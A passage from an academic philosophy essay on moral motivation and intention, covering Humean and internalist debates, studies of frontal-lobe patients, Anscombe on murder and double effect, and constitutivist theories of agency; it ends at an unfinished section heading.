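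J. L. Mackie concluded, more drastically, that all moral judgements are false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains, he took them to be beliefs about properties that would move anyone who grasped them, as Plato thought knowledge of the Good would, and he thought that nothing has such properties. Later philosophers, including many who believe in moral facts, have replied that a moral fact need not move everyone who recognises it, since a weak-willed person might still do nothing.

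### Hume's passions

The third claim is known as the *Humean theory of motivation*. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that morality moves people to act, that reason alone cannot, and that moral distinctions therefore do not come from reason. He thought that reason discovers only relations of ideas and matters of fact. A merchant can add up his debts and find out which of his ships is late, but neither discovery will move him unless he wants to pay his creditors or sell his cargo.

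Anscombe complained that Hume implicitly defined "passion" so that aiming at anything counts as having one. Suppose a woman gets up at five to drive a friend to the airport because she promised to, and feels nothing but tired. Hume could say that a calm passion moved her, one that people know by its effects more than by how it feels. But if its only effect is that she gets up, saying that a passion moved her just means that she was aiming to keep her promise. It is then trivially true that nobody acts without a passion, so this can't show that her aim didn't come from reason.

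Anscombe accepted that people want what they pursue, since she made "trying to get" the basic sign of wanting. Her objection is therefore compatible with a weak form of the third claim, that whoever acts intentionally wants something, but Hume needed the stronger claim that the wanting never results from a judgement.

### Does the desire come first?

Smith defends the Humean theory by defining desire through its direction of fit rather than through feelings. The belief that there is milk in the fridge tends to disappear when you look and find none, whereas the desire for milk tends to remain and lead you to buy some. Smith argues that being motivated means having a goal, and that having a goal means being disposed to make the world fit it, so anyone who is motivated has a desire. He adds that no single state could be both a belief and a desire that something is so, because that state would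 have to both disappear and persist when you discovered that it isn't so.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Little replies that the state could have the two directions of fit towards different things. A kind woman might believe that her friend's pain *ought to be* relieved and desire that it *be* relieved. Seeing that he is still in pain gives her no evidence against her belief, and her desire can then move her to help him. This shows that such a state is possible, but not that anyone is ever in one.

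In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel granted that a desire accompanies every intentional action. He distinguished desires that come over people, such as hunger, from desires they arrive at for a reason. A hungry man who finds his fridge empty comes to want to go shopping, and his hunger and the empty fridge explain this desire just as they explain the shopping. Nagel thought that a judgement can produce a desire without any earlier desire. Someone who realises that her tooth will hurt next month comes to want to see a dentist now. A Humean will say that she already had a general desire not to suffer in future. Nagel would answer that the only evidence for this general desire is that she responds to the reason.

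John McDowell applied a similar idea to virtue. He imagined someone who treats a shy and sensitive person kindly, and someone else who has the same information but is unmoved. McDowell held that the second person doesn't fully understand what it means for someone to be shy. The kind person sees the situation differently, and we credit her with a desire to help *because* this way of seeing it moves her. His account fits people who learn tact and describe the change as noticing more. But the account needs some sign of full understanding other than being moved, or it will be as trivial as Anscombe thought Hume's theory was.

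Examples have not settled the dispute. Russ Shafer-Landau imagines a woman who wrongly believes she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds nothing there that interests her, and leaves to become a carpenter. He thinks a belief made her enrol, since she never had the desire. The Humean can reply that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what it was like, or that she wanted to please her parents. Brain research would have to be unusually precise to help. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that many opponents of Hume already accept that a desire precedes every normal action, so the research would have to show whether the desire also precedes the moral belief. Davidson's causalism is neutral here, because it requires a desire to cause the action, whatever the source of that desire.

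Nagel and McDowell successfully answer the argument from direction of fit, because that argument establishes only that a motivated person has a desire. But they haven't shown that a moral belief would produce a desire in *everybody*, as the second claim requires.

### Gin and petrol

In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams asked what people have reason to do. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why. But Williams denied that the man *has* a reason to drink it. In the terms used for Nora, the man has a motivating reason but no normative one.

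Williams therefore tied a person's reasons to what the person could become motivated to do by reasoning soundly, without false beliefs, from his existing motives, rather than to whatever he happens to want. These motives include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. The reasoning can include vividly imagining what an option would be like, which may create a new desire or destroy an old one. On this view, a person can have reasons he doesn't know about. If the man has drunk the petrol and wants to live, he has a reason to telephone a doctor, even if he still thinks it was gin.

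On this view, someone whom no sound reasoning of this kind could move has no reason to act differently. Williams later gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. We can call him selfish and brutal, and say it would be better if he changed. But if nothing in him could lead him to change by reasoning, Williams thought, it is bluff to tell him that he *has a reason* to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this view about reasons is separate from the view that moral judgements motivate. It leaves open whether the husband agrees that his conduct is wrong.

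Christine Korsgaard replied that Williams's condition rules out very little by itself. It implies that reasons must be able to move people who reason well, but it leaves open whether good reasoning could lead a callous man to care about his wife. Kant thought it could, and Williams would need to refute Kant to rule this out. McDowell replied that the husband might come to see his wife's misery properly through something like a conversion, without being argued into it. If he then sees it correctly, he already had a reason before the conversion but failed to see it.

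McDowell's reply is attractive because people who have changed in this way often say that they had been blind. But a man converted to cruelty can say the same. To tell the two changes apart, McDowell needs a standard of correct vision that doesn't depend on the man's motives. Once we have called the husband brutal by that standard, Williams's challenge is to explain what we add by saying that he also has a reason to stop.

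### Morality and etiquette

Philippa Foot had reached a similar conclusion in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). Kant called an imperative *hypothetical* if it depends on what someone wants. For example, "You should take the 9.15 train" stops applying to Priya if she no longer wants to go to Leeds. He held that moral imperatives are *categorical*, meaning that they apply regardless of what anyone wants. We do seem to treat them this way, since we don't withdraw "you shouldn't steal" when we learn that the thief doesn't care about honesty.

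Foot observed that etiquette works in the same way. It requires you to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if you think the rule is silly. Yet few people believe that someone who doesn't care about etiquette has a reason to obey it. So the fact that a "should" applies to people regardless of their desires does not show that they have a reason to comply. A Kantian who thinks moral rules give everyone such a reason must explain what those rules have that etiquette lacks. Foot could find nothing, and concluded that someone who rejects morality may be a villain without being irrational.

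Many readers feared that morality would collapse if people believed this. Foot replied that people who care about justice do have reasons to be just, and compared them to volunteers in an army. She noted that the citizens of Leningrad were not troubled during the siege by the thought that their defence depended on a loyalty they might not have had.

Foot later decided that she had been wrong to assume that a person's reasons must come from his desires or interests. She was influenced by Warren Quinn, who asked why being rational should be so important if it means only pursuing one's ends efficiently, however disgraceful they are. Ordinary judgement doesn't always make reasons depend on present desires either. A man who ruins his health for some trifling pleasure is foolish even if he doesn't now care what happens to him at sixty. Foot saw no ground for denying that justice could give him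 a reason regardless of his present desires if prudence could. By *Natural Goodness* (2001), she held that someone who ignores the claims of justice reasons badly about what to do.

The comparison with prudence shifts the burden of proof, but the two cases differ. The man will probably care about his health when he loses it, whereas the villain may never care about the people he robs. Foot still had to explain what makes a lifelong villain's reasoning defective if it serves his ends and he regrets nothing.

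### The amoralist

Foot's villain may not make moral judgements at all, so externalists need an *amoralist*, who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong but is not at all inclined to avoid it. Hare answered that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Smith compares him to someone blind from birth who uses a device to identify colours. The blind man may correctly call tomatoes red, but we might doubt that he fully understands the word. Externalists reply that we can tell that the man is blind without asking how well he understands "red", whereas the only evidence that the amoralist doesn't understand "wrong" is that he doesn't care.

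Smith's main argument for internalism is that motives change when judgements do. If a good woman who has protested outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop. An externalist has to explain this change by a further desire, and Smith thinks only a desire to do whatever is right could explain it. But if Nora drove Tom to hospital only because she wanted to do whatever was right, she did not care about him for his own sake. Smith calls this sort of motivation a fetish.

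Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that Nora could have both concerns. A wish to be moral might first lead her to want to help Tom, and she might then keep wanting to without thinking about morality. Many people come to care this way about someone they first visited out of duty. This is not a fetish, so Smith's argument does not refute externalism.

Smith qualifies his internalism. He holds that judging an act right is, roughly, believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A person who believes this but has no desire to do the act is irrational by her own standards. The second of the three claims now says that anyone who makes a moral judgement is motivated *or irrational*, which is consistent with the other two. Stocker's depressed man, who sees that getting up would be good but has no wish to, is therefore not a counterexample. But Smith also has to claim that all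 fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances, and it is hard to see how he could show that this would be true of Foot's villain if he were fully rational.

### Patients with frontal damage

Adina Roskies thought neurologists had already found real amoralists. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argued that internalism is either too weak to be interesting or false, and cited people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, describe EVR, the best known of these patients. He kept his intelligence after his injury, but could take hours to choose a restaurant, driving to each one to see how busy it was. Despite warnings from family and friends, he put all his savings into a business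 with a man his former employer had dismissed, and went bankrupt.

Patients whose frontal damage has caused sociopathic behavior can talk sensibly about conduct. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, found that one such patient could still access and process social knowledge. Yet Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, reported that patients had abnormal bodily responses to socially meaningful stimuli, although they responded normally to a loud noise. Roskies concluded that these patients make the same moral judgements as other people but are not moved by them.

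Some internalists reply that the patients only repeat what others call wrong. Michael Cholbi proposed that they reason hypothetically, and can work out what follows if slavery is wrong without believing that it is. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that nobody could reply to "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" from hypothetical premises alone, and that the patients answer such questions as healthy people do. Cholbi also argued that a person does not believe something unless she behaves as believers characteristically do. Roskies pointed out that if this means being motivated, he has assumed internalism in order to defend it. She compared the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories of facts but keep the old ones. On her model, people need the ventromedial region to acquire moral concepts, and later to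 connect moral thoughts with emotion and action, but not to keep the concepts.

Roskies wins this exchange, but her evidence that the patients are unmoved is weaker than her evidence that they have moral beliefs. Internalists never claimed that people always do what they think right, so bad conduct does not show that a patient felt no inclination to behave better. An abnormal bodily response doesn't show this either. EVR's troubles also had more to do with prudence than with morality, and it is unclear whether he judged at the time that he ought to keep his savings. He could not settle on a restaurant, so he seems practically irrational quite apart from any moral indifference. Smith's qualified version of internalism therefore already accommodates him, without the circularity in Cholbi's argument.

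A better experiment supports the view that such patients have a weaker motive to help others, rather than none. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compares 25 patients with 15 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 who had none. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten patients. Participants could rest or squeeze a handle for money, which went either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. The patients earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either control group did, but not reliably less for themselves. They still worked for the stranger on many trials. The researchers didn't ask them whether they thought they *ought* to help, so the experiment can't show a gap between judgement and motivation.

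An internalist might still suggest that the patients are less motivated because they hold their moral judgements less firmly. This would save internalism if motivation always varied with how firmly a person holds a judgement, but two people can be equally sure that factory farming is wrong even though only one of them campaigns against it.

Later studies also cast doubt on Roskies and Cholbi's shared view that the patients' moral thinking is intact. In *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* (2018), patients did worse than both comparison groups at judging whether actions were wrong, and wrongful acts shown as distractions influenced them less. Age at injury seems to matter. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that people injured while growing up made more self-interested moral judgements. In the University of Iowa's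 *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, Daniel Tranel, one of the researchers, says that patients injured as adults judged self-serving acts normally. That fits Roskies's model, in which the region matters most for learning. But even if patients injured as adults kept their views about selfishness, other judgements seem to change. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients are more willing than others to approve of killing one person to save several. When judging other people's actions, patients also give more weight to whether they caused harm and less to whether the harm was intentional.

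## Does it matter whether a harm was intended or only foreseen?

Healthy adults usually condemn a harm more strongly if someone caused it intentionally. Anscombe held that the killer's intention can determine whether a killing is murder. If she was right, the moral prohibition on murder depends directly on a theory of intention, and a mistaken theory will lead philosophers to misunderstand what murder is.

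### What Truman signed

In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) explained why she had opposed Oxford's honorary degree for Truman, who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She reports that the colleague who defended the degree argued that Truman had not made the bombs, and that nobody is responsible just because "his is the signature at the foot of the order". Truman moved his pen to sign the order, signed the order to have the bombs dropped, and had them dropped to kill so many people that Japan would surrender. Cremaschi finds the theory behind this analysis of the signature in Anscombe's *Intention*, where a man working a pump likewise performs one action that can be described in several ways.

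Anscombe charged that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are not harming anyone, which in war means those who are neither fighting nor supplying others with the means to fight. A blameless conscript is not innocent in this sense until he surrenders, while a farmer is innocent even if soldiers may eat his wheat.

She accepted that the bombs had probably saved many lives, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. She blamed that choice on their demand for unconditional surrender, and pointed out that Japan had twice asked Stalin to mediate. But the charge of murder would stand even if the Allies had had no other way to end the war.

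Truman had told Americans that the first bomb fell on a military base. Could he say that he was attacking soldiers, and that everyone else died by accident? When attackers can destroy their target only by aiming at a place full of people who are harming nobody, Anscombe writes that one "cannot very well say they died by accident", and she calls this murder too. By contrast, someone who attacks many munitions factories and dockyards is certain to kill some innocent people, but he does not murder them if he is as careful as he can be. A Dutch correspondent had told her that the British bombed the dykes of Zeeland to trap retreating Germans and drowned hundreds of people, and she thought that he had a point.

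On Anscombe's view, only some unintended killings are murder. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reconstructs her account from published and unpublished papers. The intentional killing of the innocent is the "hard core" of murder. Around it lies a penumbra of other cases, such as burning down a house for the insurance without caring whether anyone is inside. The man at the pump who was "only doing his job" seems to belong there, so Anscombe can call him a murderer without saying that he meant to poison anybody. In another case, a driver is rushing a bomb out of town before it explodes when a policeman jumps on to his car and blocks his view. The driver swerves to shake the policeman off, knowing that the traffic may kill him, but Anscombe would not call the driver a murderer.

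Stuchlik also explains why Anscombe denied that "murder" just means wrongful killing. If it did, the commandment against murder would mean only "don't kill when killing is wrong", and people would have to decide that a killing was wrong before they could call it murder. Anscombe wanted to argue from "this is murder" to "don't do it", so she needed to identify the central cases of murder by what the killer intends, without first asking whether the killing is permissible.

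### A child and a prison sentence

Anscombe traced her colleagues' confusion to Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he proposed that in exact discussions of morals or law we should count as intended all the consequences an agent foresees "as certain or probable". He knew that people usually use "intended" only for the consequences someone wants. But he thought everyone would agree that we can't escape responsibility for a bad effect we foresaw by saying we didn't want it.

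As an account of intention, this is plainly wrong. In an example of Stuchlik's, someone takes a medicine that he knows will give him a stomach ache. If you ask why he is giving himself a stomach ache, he will say he can't get the medicine's benefit without it. He won't mention anything good about having one.

Anscombe did not expect anyone to defend the definition. She worried more that people could give it up and still hold that a man is just as responsible for a bad effect he can foresee but does not intend as for one he intends. Sandis (2020), in *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe*, says that she saw consequentialism primarily as a view about responsibility. This helps explain why she did not count Mill as a consequentialist, since she thought he had distinguished intended from foreseen consequences.

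Anscombe's example is a man who has to support a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he no longer wanted to pay, and also bad to stop in order to make somebody else do something, even something admirable. He then has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he can't support the child. Anscombe doesn't say what the disgraceful act is, so suppose officials want him to give false evidence against a neighbour. He foresees that the child will go without if he refuses, but that is not why he refuses.

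She argues that, on Sidgwick's view, the man is as responsible for the child's loss as if he had deliberately stopped paying. He therefore has to weigh abandoning the child against lying about his neighbour, and may well find the lie less bad. Once he thinks this way, she says, he can reasonably consider only the consequences. If he expects the court to acquit his neighbour anyway, he may even accuse him of a capital crime. If the neighbour hangs, the man can say that he isn't responsible for the death because he did not foresee it.

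Anscombe's argument here is too quick. A follower of Sidgwick can blame people for what they *ought* to have foreseen, and anyone who lies to a court in a capital case ought to foresee a hanging. But this reply does not cover a liar who calculates carefully and is unlucky. He might have had excellent evidence that the judge would dismiss the case, but then the judge fell ill and a harsher one took over. If only foreseeable consequences count, we have to treat the hanging like a death after a sensible operation. Anscombe held that a man is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad actions and "gets no credit for the good ones", which seems right about perjury. But her principle depends on our being able to recognise a bad action before we consider its expected consequences, which a consequentialist denies.

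Sidgwick's view of responsibility also does not imply that only consequences matter. Ross could still tell the man to weigh the badness of lying itself, regardless of its consequences, against the child's loss. Anscombe attributes a stronger claim to Sidgwick than he made. He said that we are responsible for what we foresee, but not that we are always *equally* responsible for it, and elsewhere in the book he postponed the question of how far this responsibility extends.

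But if we are equally responsible for what we intend and what we foresee, it is hard to see how any act could be forbidden regardless of its consequences. Suppose the man must never abandon the child and must never bear false witness. If going to prison counts as abandoning the child, he will break one of these rules whatever he does. Anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions needs to show that they can't conflict, and one way is to distinguish intended from foreseen harm. Distinguishing what people do from what they allow to happen might help this man, who would merely stop paying, but it would not help someone who bombs a dockyard. This is why the theory of intention mattered so much to Anscombe. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) describes the existence of such prohibitions as a hidden thesis behind the three she announced.

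### Double effect

Catholic moralists had long relied on a distinction of this kind. Thomas Aquinas argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The *doctrine of double effect* grew out of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version by Joseph Mangan (1949), on which someone may do what she foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

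1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. She has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer added that she must try to keep the harm small, even at some risk or cost to herself.

The usual illustration compares two bombers. A tactical bomber attacks an arms factory and foresees that a hundred people living beside it will die. A terror bomber attacks a residential district to kill a hundred people so that their government will lose heart and surrender. The tactical bomber may satisfy all four conditions if the factory is important enough. The terror bomber cannot, because the deaths are his means of forcing a surrender, even if he deeply regrets them. If the residents had left town the night before, the tactical bomber could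 welcome their absence and still attack, but the terror bomber would have no reason to.

Double effect does not make foreseen deaths unimportant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber for never mentioning a duty to warn civilians or move them away, although customary humanitarian law includes one. Anscombe defended only a weaker claim, which she called the *principle of side effects*: the prohibition on murder does not cover every unintended death that people cause. The principle does not settle which of those deaths they may cause.

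### Only seeming dead

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber does not need anybody to die. His plan will work if the civilians *seem* dead until the war is over. So he can say that he intends only to make them seem dead, and merely foresees that they will die, because killing them is the only way to do that. If he is right, the doctrine of double effect permits the bombing it was supposed to forbid. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, because the death seems too close to what the bomber intends for him to call it a side effect.

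The problem is awkward for Anscombe, because one of her own tests seems to support the bomber. She held that a man isn't acting for a purpose if he would carry on after learning that his action won't achieve it. This bomber would carry on if he learned that his victims would later revive.

She distrusted such excuses, and First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes her complaint about "double-think about double-effect" in war. In her 1982 address *Action, Intention and ‘Double Effect’*, she imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a man stuck in the exit. They could blow him up with dynamite, or open another exit by moving a rock that would roll down and crush his head. Using the dynamite would kill him as a means of escape, whereas his death under the rock would do nothing to help them.

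An agent can't choose the most innocent description of his action and reject the others. The circumstances, and the immediate facts about the means he has chosen, determine which descriptions he must accept. Anscombe compared saying that one is only moving a rock, or only clearing a passage, to saying that one is only moving a knife through a certain region of space when there is a human neck there.

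This is convincing about the knife, but it leaves open how immediate a fact has to be. The rock will crush the man's head as surely as the knife will cut the neck. Anscombe did not want to let the cavers move the rock, and she proposed a further principle that the "intrinsic certainty" of a victim's death can make causing it murder, even as a side effect. Stuchlik objects that people who live next to a bombed military target are also very likely to die. Her principle therefore seems to condemn the tactical bomber, whom double effect was supposed to excuse.

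Warren Quinn asked whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something that serves his purpose because they are involved, rather than trying to show that the terror bomber intends the deaths. He called this *direct* agency. The terror bomber needs people under his bombs, even if he only wants them to seem dead, whereas the tactical bomber has no use for the people beside the factory. Quinn thought that harm caused through direct agency needs a stronger justification but is not always wrong.

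Quinn's distinction works for the bombers, but it also covers many acts that nobody wants to forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who tries a dangerous operation because the patient will certainly die without it. She deliberately involves him in something to further her purpose, and if he dies during the operation, the harm came from his involvement. Quinn can reply that she is acting for the patient's own benefit, but then direct agency alone does not explain why terror bombing is wrong. Direct agency also could not support Anscombe's view that no benefit, however large, could justify murder.

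Delaney, in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, asks how far the ordinary concept of intention supports double effect. He argues that many of the acts the doctrine traditionally forbids involve *targeting* innocent people. If a man aims his bombs at a crowd, we ordinarily say that he means to harm the people in it, even if he says he only needs them to lie still for a while. This fits Anscombe's remark about attackers who can't say that their victims died by accident. It is also a more modest solution than the others, since it doesn't try to measure how close a death must be to the agent's plan. But anyone who relies on ordinary usage has to account for Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has clearly solved the problem.

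### Advice for a pilot

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intention affects whether an act is permissible. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. It would be very strange to reply that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. We would be telling him to examine his own mind when he had asked about the town and the war.

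In a later example of Thomson's, a dying patient is in terrible pain that only a lethal dose of a drug can relieve. (Palliative care specialists regard it as a myth that properly given opioids hasten death, so such cases are mostly imaginary.) Suppose the only doctor available would inject the drug in order to kill him. Double effect seems to imply that the doctor may not inject it and that the patient must go on suffering because of her intention, which Thomson thought could not be right.

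Sidgwick wrote that when two motives prompt exactly the same action, he was not conscious of any power to make himself act from one and not the other. In an example he took from Bentham, a man prosecutes someone he hates and believes to be guilty. Sidgwick thought that if it is clearly the man's duty to prosecute, and nobody else could do it as well, it would be absurd to tell him not to prosecute just because he can't get rid of his malice.

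T. M. Scanlon turned these doubts into a general argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He held that questions about permissibility arise for someone deciding what to do. She asks "May I do this?" and answers by weighing the reasons for and against it, such as how many people the raid would kill and what it would achieve. Her own intention is not one of these reasons. She forms it by deciding which of them to act on, so she can't consult it to find out whether she may act.

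Scanlon thought that terror bombing is wrong. On his view, killing is generally prohibited, with an exception in war for attacks on military targets, and the demoralising effect of civilian deaths doesn't bring a raid under that exception. A raid on a district with no factory is therefore wrong, whatever the pilot intends. If there is a factory that justifies the raid, a commander who orders it because he wants the civilians dead acts permissibly but for an appalling reason. Scanlon thought that double effect attracts people because they use the same moral principles to decide what to do and to criticise how others decided. The commander's intention shows what is wrong with his reasoning, and people can easily mistake this for something wrong with the raid.

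Defenders of double effect reply that the pilot decides on more than one movement of his hand. If he is bombing in order to kill, he will wait for people to come out of the shelters, and return if too few have died. Sidgwick made a similar point about the malicious prosecutor, who may be tempted to insult his enemy or take unfair advantage of him, and can and should resist. An intention is a plan for a whole course of action, and we can ask whether someone may adopt it. But Scanlon can say that each of these further acts is wrong because of what it does to people, and that the intention only helps us to predict them. The defenders' reply also doesn't apply to Thomson's doctor if a kind doctor would give the same dose and neither would do anything more.

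A better reply is that the pilot can ask what the raid is for instead of examining his own mind. Anscombe never thought of an intention as an object inside the agent that he could inspect. If the pilot's commander says that they have to kill enough people to make the government give in, the pilot has learned what he needed to know, which is a fact about the plan. Matthew Hanser argues along these lines that we judge whether it is permissible for someone to act for certain reasons, not whether an act is permissible apart from any reason. Under double effect, people who are deliberating should then not count the good that innocent people's deaths would do as a reason for killing them. This is advice about reasons, which are what Scanlon said an agent should look at.

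He could accept that advice and still disagree about the commander who has sufficient reason to destroy the factory but acts only to bring about the deaths. Thomson and Scanlon seem right that the agent's aim is no reason to stop the raid or the doctor's injection. But it doesn't follow that the doctor does nothing wrong. If she injects the drug in order to kill her patient, it is natural to say that she murders him, and that this is something she does, not merely a fault in her reasoning. Scanlon would answer that she gave the injection she ought to have given. Anscombe's followers can agree but add that she ought to have given it to relieve his pain. If Sidgwick was right that she can't choose between her motives, she may be unable to do that. But a doctor who can't stop hating a patient can still make his comfort her aim, and count the treatment a success if he unexpectedly lives.

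### What is left of the first thesis

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, philosophers can work out what is permissible without the theory of intention that Anscombe thought ethics should wait for. For example, they can forbid any killing that could be justified only by the good that innocent people's deaths would do. This rule depends on how the good comes about, not on what the killer intends. It would rule out terror bombing, and Truman's order too if destroying the two cities helped to end the war only through the deaths of innocent people.

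A rule based only on causes would still face the problem of closeness. The terror bomber's victims help to end the war by seeming dead, and strictly speaking their deaths add nothing. A philosopher who defends such a rule must therefore say how closely a death has to be connected with whatever brings about the good. Otherwise the rule will permit terror bombing, just as double effect did.

Anscombe's first thesis also didn't rest on permissibility alone, since her argument for it began by asking how an unjust man is a bad man and how a virtue is related to the acts that display it. Scanlon agrees that a person's intentions matter when we judge how well she decided, so he has not shown that we can answer those questions without understanding intention. Some wrongs include an intention in their definition. Someone who borrows money and promises to repay it makes a lying promise only if she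 doesn't intend to keep it. Scanlon accepts that intention can affect permissibility in cases like this, where other people are relying on that intention.

His argument also depends on claims about action. He assumes that an agent chooses what to do by looking at reasons, and that her intention is not among the things she considers. Hanser replies that she decides to do something *for* a reason, which is a rival account of what people choose. We can't tell who is right by collecting more verdicts about bombers and doctors, since the two could agree on every verdict and still disagree about what people choose.

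## Can ethics be founded on what it is to act or to live a human life?

Even if we settled whether Scanlon or Hanser is right about what people choose, we might still not know which reasons are good. *Constitutivists* hope to learn this too from studying action. They hold that some norms of conduct follow from what it is to act, so they apply to anyone who acts, whatever she wants. If they are right, even robbers who plan flawlessly fail at something they are all trying to do. Philosophers closer to Anscombe start instead from what it is to live a human life, and argue that injustice is a defect in a human being much as lameness is a defect in a wolf.

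### Acting as a whole

Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) gives the boldest constitutivist argument. It starts from standards that come with being a certain kind of thing. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer 2017) explains these standards with Korsgaard's example of a house, which has to provide shelter and so needs walls and a roof. A house with a hole in the roof is a bad house, and something with neither roof nor walls isn't a house at all. Korsgaard thinks that asking why an action should meet the standards that make it an action is as odd as asking why a house should keep the rain out.

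Korsgaard holds that to act is to make yourself the cause of something. To be a *cause*, you must take means that will work. The cause must also be *yourself*, and not some force at work inside you, and Korsgaard derives Kant's categorical imperative from this second requirement. Suppose Nora wants to go to the sea on Saturday but also wants to visit her sick friend Tom. If the stronger desire simply wins, Korsgaard thinks, Nora has only watched it happen and hasn't chosen anything. To choose, she must regard something besides the two desires as herself. Korsgaard says that this is a principle, perhaps that sick friends come before outings.

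Because a principle also covers other occasions and other people, Korsgaard concludes that nobody can will something for one occasion with no implication for similar ones. Someone who tried would be "a mere heap" of impulses, with no agent directing them. She therefore holds that anyone who acts must act on a law they will universally, as the categorical imperative requires.

Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that what Nora identifies with has to be a principle. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's case of a mother who has concluded that the reasons favour giving her child up for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't do it. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she sides with her desire to keep this child. She needn't want other mothers to do the same, or think that she would do it again with another child.

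Korsgaard says in a footnote that a person who willed like this could think of herself only as the one acting on whatever she is now acting on, which is an empty thought. Garnett answers that the mother knows what kind of desire she has. A child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but he wants that one and not another exactly like it. The mother's refusal seems as clearly hers as anything a person does. Korsgaard could say that the mother was following a principle after all, such as that mothers keep their children, but the only evidence that she was following it would be that she kept her child.

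### From my law to ours

Even if Korsgaard's argument works, the robbers can satisfy the categorical imperative. A robber can act every time on the principle "Take what you can from people who can't stop you", and he may be willing for everyone else to act on it too. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative from what she calls the *moral law*, which tells us to act only on principles that all rational beings "could act on together in a workable cooperative system". The moral content comes from the requirement that they could act on these principles together, and she needs a further argument to get from the categorical imperative to that requirement.

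Korsgaard argues that reasons are *public*, so nothing can be a reason for one person alone. If Priya decides on Tuesday to visit her brother on Saturday, her decision is useless unless she still treats Tuesday's reasons as reasons on Saturday, even if her mood has changed. Korsgaard thinks that people who act together must likewise treat each other's reasons as reasons. To agree on a train, Priya and her brother must each treat the other's difficulties as relevant to the choice, not just as obstacles to get round. Korsgaard concludes that a person can remain a unified agent only by acting on reasons she could share with anyone.

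The comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Priya has good reason to respect Tuesday's decision because she will be the one who has the ticket and enjoys the visit on Saturday. She has no such connection with a stranger. People also share reasons with some people and not with others. When the robbers choose a night for the robbery, they consider one another's difficulties but ignore their victim's, and their plan doesn't fail because of it.

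Korsgaard thinks that wicked people are less unified than they look. If conforming to the categorical imperative is part of what makes something an action, then bad actions, such as robbery, seem impossible. Partly to avoid this result, she treats unity as a matter of degree, so that a robbery is an action in the way that a shabby house is a house. Garnett replies that willing universally doesn't seem to come in degrees, since a person acts either on some principle or on none. Pauer-Studer adds that evil often takes careful planning, and that the planners may be as unified as anyone.

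Korsgaard also borrows Plato's idea that a soul, like a city, can have a bad constitution and live by honour, prudence or an obsession. This describes many bad people well. But Pauer-Studer points out that it assumes a person can govern herself by laws other than the categorical imperative, and Korsgaard's argument for morality was that there are no such laws.

### Making sense on Fifth Avenue

Velleman, who regards intention as a kind of belief, gives action a more modest aim. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he imagines you are walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly realise that you don't know what you are doing. You stop until you remember. Velleman thinks people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire influences them whenever they act, though they seldom notice it. They tend to do what makes sense to them, given their wishes, habits and ideas about themselves. On this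 view, action aims at making sense to the agent, just as belief aims at truth, and a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense.

Nothing moral follows directly from the aim of understanding oneself. A man who thinks of himself as ruthless understands himself very well when he ruins a competitor. In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman claims only that the aim pushes people towards morality. We make sense of ourselves more easily when others can make sense of us too, so people gradually settle on ways of living that they can all follow. He compares them to actors who improvise together, each playing himself. But a society can settle on slavery, and everyone in it may understand the arrangement perfectly. Velleman can admit this because he never claimed that agency rules slavery out, but then he can't use agency alone to explain what is bad about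 a slave owner.

### Why be an agent?

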